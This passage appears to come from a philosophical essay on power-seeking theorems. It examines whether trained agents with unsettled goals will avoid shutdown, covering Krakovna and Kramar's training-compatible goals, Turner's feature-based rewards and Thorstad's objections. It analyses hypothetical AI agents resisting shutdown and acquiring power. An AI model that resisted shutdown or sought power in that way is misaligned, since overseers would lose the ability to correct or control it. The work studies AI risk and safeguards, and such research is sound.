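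The balance between penalties and bonuses doesn't help when an agent's goal is unsettled. Suppose the agent's admissible goals include one with a penalty of 0.5 and one with a bonus of 0.5, and that before either is applied, the best new outcome is worth 0.2 more than the present one. Under the first goal, keeping the present outcome is better by 0.3, and under the second, acquiring is better by 0.7. The bonus cancels out the penalty in an average over many agents, but "It will acquire" is still false of this agent under the goal with the penalty, so the prediction is indeterminate.

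### Excluding goals without begging the question

Anyone who predicts acquisition under every admissible goal has to show that none of those goals penalises acquisition enough to make the agent refuse it. Excluding such goals because an agent with one wouldn't seek power assumes the very point in dispute. These goals are plausible enough to take seriously, since researchers design them on purpose and many people have similar scruples about theft.

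A more neutral rule would admit only goals about outcomes and exclude all goals about the agent's own actions. This excludes goals that reward the act of acquiring as well as goals that penalise it, so it doesn't obviously favour either side. But a particular agent may still have goals about its own actions. The rule also excludes less than it appears to, because an outcome can include facts about how it came about, such as whether the agent's money is stolen. It would also admit a goal that rewards the present state of a forest, since that goal is about an outcome on any view.

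Past choices are better evidence. Suppose an agent acquired a toolbox when it could have done without one, and the facts about the agent settle that it chose optimally. Then under every admissible goal, the toolbox must be worth at least as much as the agent's dislike of acquiring it, even though both amounts may be unsettled. This link is like Fine's penumbral connections between borderline sentences. If the agent can now acquire a second toolbox that is more useful than the first under every admissible goal, and it dislikes acquiring this one no more than it disliked acquiring the first, "it will acquire the toolbox" is super-true. The argument isn't circular, because the evidence comes from a different choice.

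The weak point is the assumption that the dislike hasn't grown. A goal that tolerates one toolbox but strongly opposes a second fits the agent's record equally well, as does a goal that tolerates any number of toolboxes but opposes taking control of a power station. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' third theorem has the same gap. It requires an upper limit on how much the agent cares about the region in question, and we can't infer one from the agent's conduct in other regions. To exclude such goals, we need to know something about how the agent's dislike increases with the size of what it takes, and a record of small acquisitions can't establish that by itself.

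## A trained agent facing shutdown: which goals remain admissible

An agent's past choices can rule out some goals and leave others possible. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the set of goals consistent with what a trained agent does in the situations it met in training. They then use Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem to argue that an agent with a goal from this set will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

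### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal that some reward function can represent, though not necessarily the reward function its developers used. They divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function is *training-compatible* if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that function.

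The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. In the training levels, wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end lead to the same actions, so both goals are training-compatible. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Training limits the rewards of the visited states, because the trained agent's actions have to be the best ones under those rewards, but it doesn't determine their exact values. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which action is best. Krakovna and Kramar argue that training doesn't limit the rewards of unvisited states, since they make no difference to the rewards the agent received in training. Shuffling rewards only among unvisited states therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.

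If an agent's goal is unsettled, the training-compatible goals are natural candidates for the admissible ones. One could object that an admissible goal must fit all of the agent's dispositions, including those that training never revealed. A trained network may already be disposed to press, or not to press, an off switch it has never seen. Goals that conflict with this disposition would then be inadmissible, and a prediction that matches the disposition would be true under every admissible goal. But an observer can't use this standard to make predictions, because they would have to know what the agent will do before knowing which goals are admissible. They have to work with the goals that fit the evidence so far.

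### A new off switch

In the problem that Krakovna and Kramar study, the trained agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action always leads to a shutdown state, which the agent also never visited. The other actions lead to other unvisited states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. No reward is negative. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward on every visit.

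Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, discounted so that a visit at the next step counts as 1 and later visits count for less. If the agent can enter a room at the next step and stay there, V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The proof has three steps:

- Suppose that shutting down is best under some training-compatible goal. Then R(shutdown) ≥ V × R(recurrent state), because the agent could have gone to the recurrent state instead. If V is above 1, shutdown must have the higher reward.
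- Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now pays the higher reward many times and shutdown pays the lower one once, so avoiding shutdown is better. Both states are unvisited, so the new goal is also training-compatible.
- Repeat this for each of the n recurrent states with V above 1. The high reward goes to a different state each time, so the swaps produce n different goals.

In every orbit, the goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. If training is equally likely to produce each training-compatible goal, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

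Suppose developers train a robot in one warehouse and then move it to another, where it can press an off switch or permanently enter one of three rooms. At a discount rate of 0.8, V is 5 for each room, so the robot shuts down only if the reward for being off is at least five times the reward for the best room. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 20, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states. Shutting down is best in the six that assign 20 to being off, because 20 is more than 5 × 3. Entering a room is best in the other 18, which is exactly the guaranteed three quarters.

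If the rewards are 20, 5, 2 and 1 instead, all 24 variants favour a room. The guaranteed majority is therefore a minimum, reached only when a goal gives one state a far higher reward than the rest. Distant rooms count for less when the discount rate is low. A room two steps away has a V above 1 only if the discount rate is above 0.5, and a room three steps away only if it is above about 0.62. This is why Krakovna and Kramar find that a higher discount rate increases the guaranteed majority.

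The result depends heavily on the assumption that shutdown gives reward only once. In the first example, the robot at the charging dock received reward at every step it was off. If the same is true in the new warehouse, six of the 24 variants favour shutdown for any four different rewards, however patient the robot is. Rewarding every step seems at least as natural, since an agent that valued being off would presumably also value staying off.

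The proof also has a small gap, because shutdown need not have the higher reward if it and the recurrent state are both worth zero. If a goal values only things in the old warehouse, every option in the new warehouse is worth zero, so the robot loses nothing by pressing the switch. This goal is plausible, since it is just what the robot learned in training, with nothing added.

### A random draw from the compatible goals

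The probability depends on how training selects among the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform random draw, which they call a simplification. A uniform draw makes sense only if rewards have an upper limit, but any draw that treats the shuffled variants of a goal alike gives the same minimum. One online critic replied that the uniform-draw assumption makes the results inapplicable to real networks such as large language models.

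The behavioural selection model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts which patterns of thought an AI system will end up with from how training selects for their consequences and from *implicit priors*, which make some patterns likelier than others before selection. On this model, two goals that fit the training record equally well need not be equally likely. For instance, a goal that treats being off as a special kind of reward might be much rarer among trained agents than among the variants if training favours simple goals, or much more common if developers often rewarded the agent for stopping.

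Critics also doubt that a network will contain a reward function that it maximises. In an online exchange about such predictions, one participant called this highly improbable. Another replied that the mathematics of utility doesn't require an agent to represent its utilities internally. This fits Hájek and Smithson's interpretivist view, on which an agent has whatever goals best make sense of its dispositions. But this view makes a random draw harder to understand, since training then need not select any one of those goals.

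### The result under every compatible goal

The argument that lets us shuffle the unvisited rewards also lets us replace them with any non-negative numbers. If being off has a reward of 1 and every other unvisited state has 0, the goal is training-compatible and favours shutdown at every discount rate. If a room has the 1 instead, the goal favours avoiding shutdown. "The robot will avoid shutdown" is therefore indeterminate if all training-compatible goals are admissible. Adding a thousand rooms would raise the guaranteed majority above 99.9 per cent, but the claim would still be indeterminate.

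Shuffling alone would not have produced the exception. In the Pac-Man game, some shuffle of any goal with a single best ending favoured death, because death gave as much reward as any other ending assigned the same number. Here shutdown gives its reward only once, and no shuffle of the values 20, 5, 2 and 1 favours it. Suppose we know that the robot's most valued state, whichever of the four it is, is worth less than five times the next best. At a discount rate of 0.8, "it will avoid shutdown" is then super-true, even if every shuffle of every admissible goal is also admissible.

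The claim that rewards for unvisited states are unlimited also needs an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the old warehouse had an off switch too, and the robot never pressed it. Being off is then an unvisited state, but its reward can't be arbitrarily high. If it were high enough, pressing the switch would have been better than what the trained robot does, and the goal would not be training-compatible by Krakovna and Kramar's definition. Swapping a high reward from an unvisited room to the off state could therefore make a training-compatible goal incompatible.

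The claim does hold if the agent tried every available action in every state it visited. No action in those states could then lead anywhere new, so someone would have to put the agent in the new situation, as when the robot's developers move it to another warehouse. If the agent didn't try every action, the options it passed up in training limit what it can value, and these limits help with predictions about every admissible goal.

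### Bounds on what shutdown is worth

In another invented example, an agent can shut down or choose from several jobs, and its goal assigns each option a total value between 0 and 1. If nothing else limits these values, one admissible goal gives every job 0.5 and shutdown 0.9, and another gives every job 0.5 but shutdown only 0.1. The agent shuts down under the first goal and works under the second, so the claim "it will avoid shutdown" is indeterminate.

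Now suppose the facts about the agent settle that shutdown is worth at most 0.4 and that at least one job is worth at least 0.5. Avoiding shutdown is then better by at least 0.1 under every admissible goal, so the prediction that the agent avoids shutdown is super-true, even if the facts don't settle which job it values most. The number of jobs makes no difference. If shutdown is worth at least 0.5 and no job is worth more than 0.4, the agent shuts down under every admissible goal, even if it has a thousand jobs available.

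These bounds must hold for every admissible goal, including blends. Two goals can favor the same option while a blend of them favors the other, as in the robot's choice between the lounge and the hallway. At a fixed discount rate, any blend of training-compatible goals is also training-compatible. We therefore can't establish the lower bound for these goals by checking only a few typical ones.

Avoidance is super-true if the best job is worth more than shutdown within each admissible goal, even if the ranges of their possible values overlap. For example, shutdown could be worth anything from 0 to 0.9, as long as the best job is always worth 0.1 more. This link between the two values is a penumbral connection. A simpler test compares the highest possible value of shutdown with the lowest possible value of the best job, but it misses cases like this.

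A small advantage to avoiding shutdown can grow as the agent becomes more patient. Krakovna and Kramar prove that V grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. Suppose that, under every admissible goal, some room that the robot can enter immediately and stay in forever gives a reward of at least 0.05 per step, while shutdown gives a single reward of at most 1. Staying in the room is then better than shutdown under all of these goals if V is above 20, which requires a discount rate above 0.95. This argument needs a minimum reward above zero. If the room's reward could be arbitrarily close to zero, then at every discount rate below 1, shutdown would be better under some admissible goal. Greater patience also doesn't help if being off is rewarded at every step.

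### Rewards built from features

If we treat unvisited states as unrelated to visited ones, some very strange goals remain admissible. In CoinRun, for example, one goal compatible with training rewards getting the coin in every training level and hitting the left-hand wall in every other level. Turner's work on more realistic reward functions suggests a way to exclude such goals. He considers rewards that depend only on *features* of a state, such as whether it contains a coin. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and shuffling a goal means shuffling its weights.

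Turner made this change because nobody can set a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots and a football program gets them for touchdowns, and most ways of reassigning those rewards among states follow no simple rule. A set of realistic reward functions may therefore not be closed under permutation of states. It may still be closed under permutation of features, and Turner looked for cases in which the results about most reward functions still hold.

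In one small grid, an agent can go left and stop on a triangle, or go right and stop on a circle or a star. Both sides also have a blank square. Suppose each shape has a different weight and at least one weight is positive. A third of the ways to assign these weights to the shapes put the highest weight on the triangle, so the other two thirds favour going right. The theorem about raw states guarantees only half, so using features strengthens the majority here.

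The symmetry can also fail. Suppose the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Swapping the coordinates doesn't turn the left-hand pair into the right-hand one. An agent with a weight of −1 on both coordinates goes left, and swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so all the variants of this goal favour the left. The theorems therefore don't guarantee a majority. But if both weights are positive under every admissible goal, "it will go right" is super-true even without the symmetry, because going right is worth more than zero and going left is worth less than zero.

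Turner's example from StarCraft II, a strategy game about gathering resources and building armies, has the same structure. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources that the player holds at the end. Turner expects three kinds of result from training:

- If every weight is zero, the network learns nothing and soon loses.
- If every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away and doesn't care whether it loses.
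- If at least one weight is positive, it gathers as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive.

He adds that nobody needs to check whether the shuffled variants are plausible in the third case, because none of them favours dying. If the admissible goals all have a positive weight and the agent is good enough at the game, "it will stay alive" is true under every one of them. A commenter questioned the second case, suggesting that a player with a large stock to get rid of might want to cripple its opponent first so that nobody could interfere. Turner replied that he was assuming a fixed opponent and the game's usual starting resources, and agreed that other games could give different results.

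The choice of features can also remove the majority for survival. With raw states, that majority might be 1,000 to 1. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are two weights to shuffle, and each orbit splits evenly between survival and death.

### Linking new situations to old ones

Some predictions about new states hold under every admissible goal because those states share features with states from training. In CoinRun, suppose the agent's goal gives weight a to reaching the coin and weight b to reaching the end of the level. The two always came together in training, so the agent's behaviour shows only that a + b is positive. If experimenters separate them and the agent can still reach both, doing neither is worth 0 and doing both is worth a + b, so doing neither is never best. "It will reach the coin or the end" is therefore super-true, although "it will reach the coin" and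 "it will reach the end" are each indeterminate.

Similar reasoning applies to the robot's off switch. Suppose its reward is w for each box it moves plus a one-off reward for being off, with no discounting. In training, it passed up the switch when it had four boxes left to move, so being off is worth at most 4w under every training-compatible goal. In the new warehouse it has five boxes to move, worth 5w. If w is positive under every admissible goal, "it will move the boxes before shutting down" is super-true. Setting w to 0.1 gives the values 0.4 and 0.5 from the earlier example, but the prediction holds for any positive w.

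A different training record can support the opposite prediction. If the robot pressed the switch in training when ten boxes were left, being off is worth at least 10w. When it faces five boxes in the new warehouse, it will therefore press the switch at once under every admissible goal with a positive w. If the record contains no choice about shutdown, the reward for being off remains unconstrained, and we can't predict whether the robot will press the switch.

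We have assumed which features the robot's goal can use. If its goal could distinguish being off in the old warehouse from being off in the new one, we could learn nothing about the second from its choices about the first. The same problem arises if a box might be worth less in the new building. These goals also fit the training record, so we need some other fact about the agent to exclude them, such as how it represents the two buildings. The more features its goal might use, the closer we come back to a separate reward for each state.

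### What an argument for catastrophe needs

Even if we could reliably predict that agents will avoid shutdown, we would still be far from predicting disaster. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to do so *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. He argues that a claim this strong needs an equally strong argument, and that the theorems don't provide one.

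The claim is strong in how much power it says agents will seek. It doesn't say that every possible goal leads them to seek that much, so Thorstad isn't asking for truth under every admissible goal. A result can be strong in one of these ways and weak in the other. "The robot will move its boxes before shutting down" might be super-true (true under every admissible goal) even though moving boxes is harmless, while "the robot will seize the warehouse" might describe something very serious but be true under only a few admissible goals.

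Thorstad's first objection, *premise shifting*, is that the theorems prove something other than power-seeking. His 2024 paper lists Krakovna and Kramar's theorem among those that show that agents pursue aims such as avoiding shutdown, but not that they pursue power. Avoiding shutdown matters to the larger argument mainly because it answers people who say we could always switch a dangerous system off. It doesn't show that the system would be dangerous, since an agent could equally well avoid shutdown in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for this.

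A second objection concerns *threat durability*, or whether the danger has an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of all the patterns available elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three rooms outside, all permanent and equally quick to reach, 80 per cent of the variants of a goal with a single best state favour Dreamland.

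If we accept this result, we have a simple way to make most agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply. But anyone who makes it must stop counting states, and so must also give up the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state. If the agent values all the Dreamland states alike, adding more of them makes no difference to a prediction about every admissible goal, as with the extra ghosts in Pac-Man.

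Thorstad objects that shuffled values tell us little about an agent's behaviour. He points out that Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include learning or training, so it can't show that an agent might easily have ended up with shuffled values. This objection is harder to apply to Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that, at least for unvisited states, the same training might have produced the shuffled goals.

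Thorstad would probably answer that good training affects how an agent values situations it has never encountered. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, 18 of the 24 shuffled variants favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Even if he has never had the chance to blackmail anyone, his character determines how he values it. If this is right, none of the variants that favour a crime is admissible, and "he will help her" is super-true.

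Three further objections in the 2024 paper develop this answer. The *wise fool problem* is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning. The second objection is to *designer neutrality*, the assumption that designers exercise little judgement about goals. For instance, Thorstad says that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason why designers would assign a low weight to the region where people live when they could assign it a high one. The third objection, *amorality*, is that many theorems leave out agents with even moderate moral understanding and motivation. Thorstad grants that such agents may be imperfect, but thinks it takes more argument to show that they would try to disempower humanity.

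Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons, which he takes as evidence of moral understanding. He also argues that a system with broad training is less likely than a simple game-playing agent to acquire the wrong goal. But a good answer to a question is weak evidence of what a system would do in situations unlike those in training, where the goals compatible with its training lead to different actions. Showing that an agent is safe in this way requires a bound on how much it could value taking power, including in new situations.

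### Predictions and precautions

Tarsney comes closest to a reply when he remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking would be enough to worry about. The argument he describes needs two more premises to get from a default tendency to seek power to catastrophic risk. The first is that it is hard to be very confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed the tendency. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power is dangerous, because it would take power from people, because its final goals would be disastrous, or because it would harm people to protect its position. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument and says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

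His remark is about what we should do, and Thorstad's demand is mostly about what we have reason to believe. The two questions need different kinds of evidence. Suppose a safeguard against an agent that resists shutdown involves a loss of 1, and an agent that resists without it causes a loss of 100. If the agent has a definite but unknown goal, the safeguard is worth using whenever the probability of resistance is above 1 per cent. Whether that probability is 50 or 99 per cent doesn't affect this decision, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the agent will do.

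If the goal is unsettled, there may be no such probability, but one can still compare losses. The safeguard risks at most an unnecessary loss of 1, while omitting it risks a loss of 100 that a loss of 1 would have prevented. Under a rule such as minimax regret, the safeguard is therefore the better choice if even one admissible goal would give the agent reason to resist shutdown.

| Question | If the goal is unknown | If the goal is unsettled |
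|---|---|---|
| Will this agent resist shutdown? | a high probability that it will | resistance is best under every admissible goal |
| Is the safeguard worth its cost? | a probability above the cost divided by the loss | resistance is best under some admissible goal, and the loss is large compared with the cost |
| Is the agent safe without it? | a very low probability of resistance | accepting shutdown is the only best choice under every admissible goal |

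An indeterminate prediction therefore isn't reassuring. If one admissible goal favours shutting down and another favours resisting, neither "it will resist shutdown" nor "it will accept shutdown" is super-true. Anyone who wants to do without the safeguard needs to show that the agent would accept shutdown under every admissible goal. For the warehouse robot, a training record in which it pressed the switch with ten boxes left would help support that claim, as long as being off and moving a box keep the same value in the new building.

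Planning for every admissible goal can cost more than the harm it prevents. If training doesn't constrain the rewards of unvisited states, almost anything the agent could do in a new situation would serve some goal compatible with its training. Suppose the agent could do any one of 200 harmful things, but only one, and each would cause a loss of 100. A separate safeguard against each, at a cost of 1, would cost 200 in total, which is more than the largest possible loss. A single safeguard that limits what the agent can do, whatever its goal, could easily be worth its cost even when 200 separate ones are not.

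The cost of the response also matters in policy. Thorstad mentions an international summit that the British government held in 2023, more than 600 million dollars given to the Future of Life Institute, and a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. He wants the case for existential risk to be strong enough to justify this level of concern. Money spent on that risk can't also go to global health or poverty, so it has to be compared with those uses. Showing only that the risk is possible may be enough to justify an inexpensive test of an off switch, but it isn't enough to justify spending more on AI risk than on malaria.

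Thorstad therefore has a good case against treating the theorems as estimates of risk. Krakovna and Kramar's result about the majority of goals concerns avoiding shutdown, and it depends on drawing the agent's goal at random. Tarsney likewise says he hasn't argued that real agents' goals will be anything close to random. He thinks the most interesting probability to calculate is the probability that an agent would seek power when it had only a limited chance of success and much to lose by failing. Calculating it would require well-motivated assumptions about where the agent's goals come from and what risks it would have to take. If the agent's goal is unsettled, we would instead need bounds on how much it could value success compared with what it would lose by failing.
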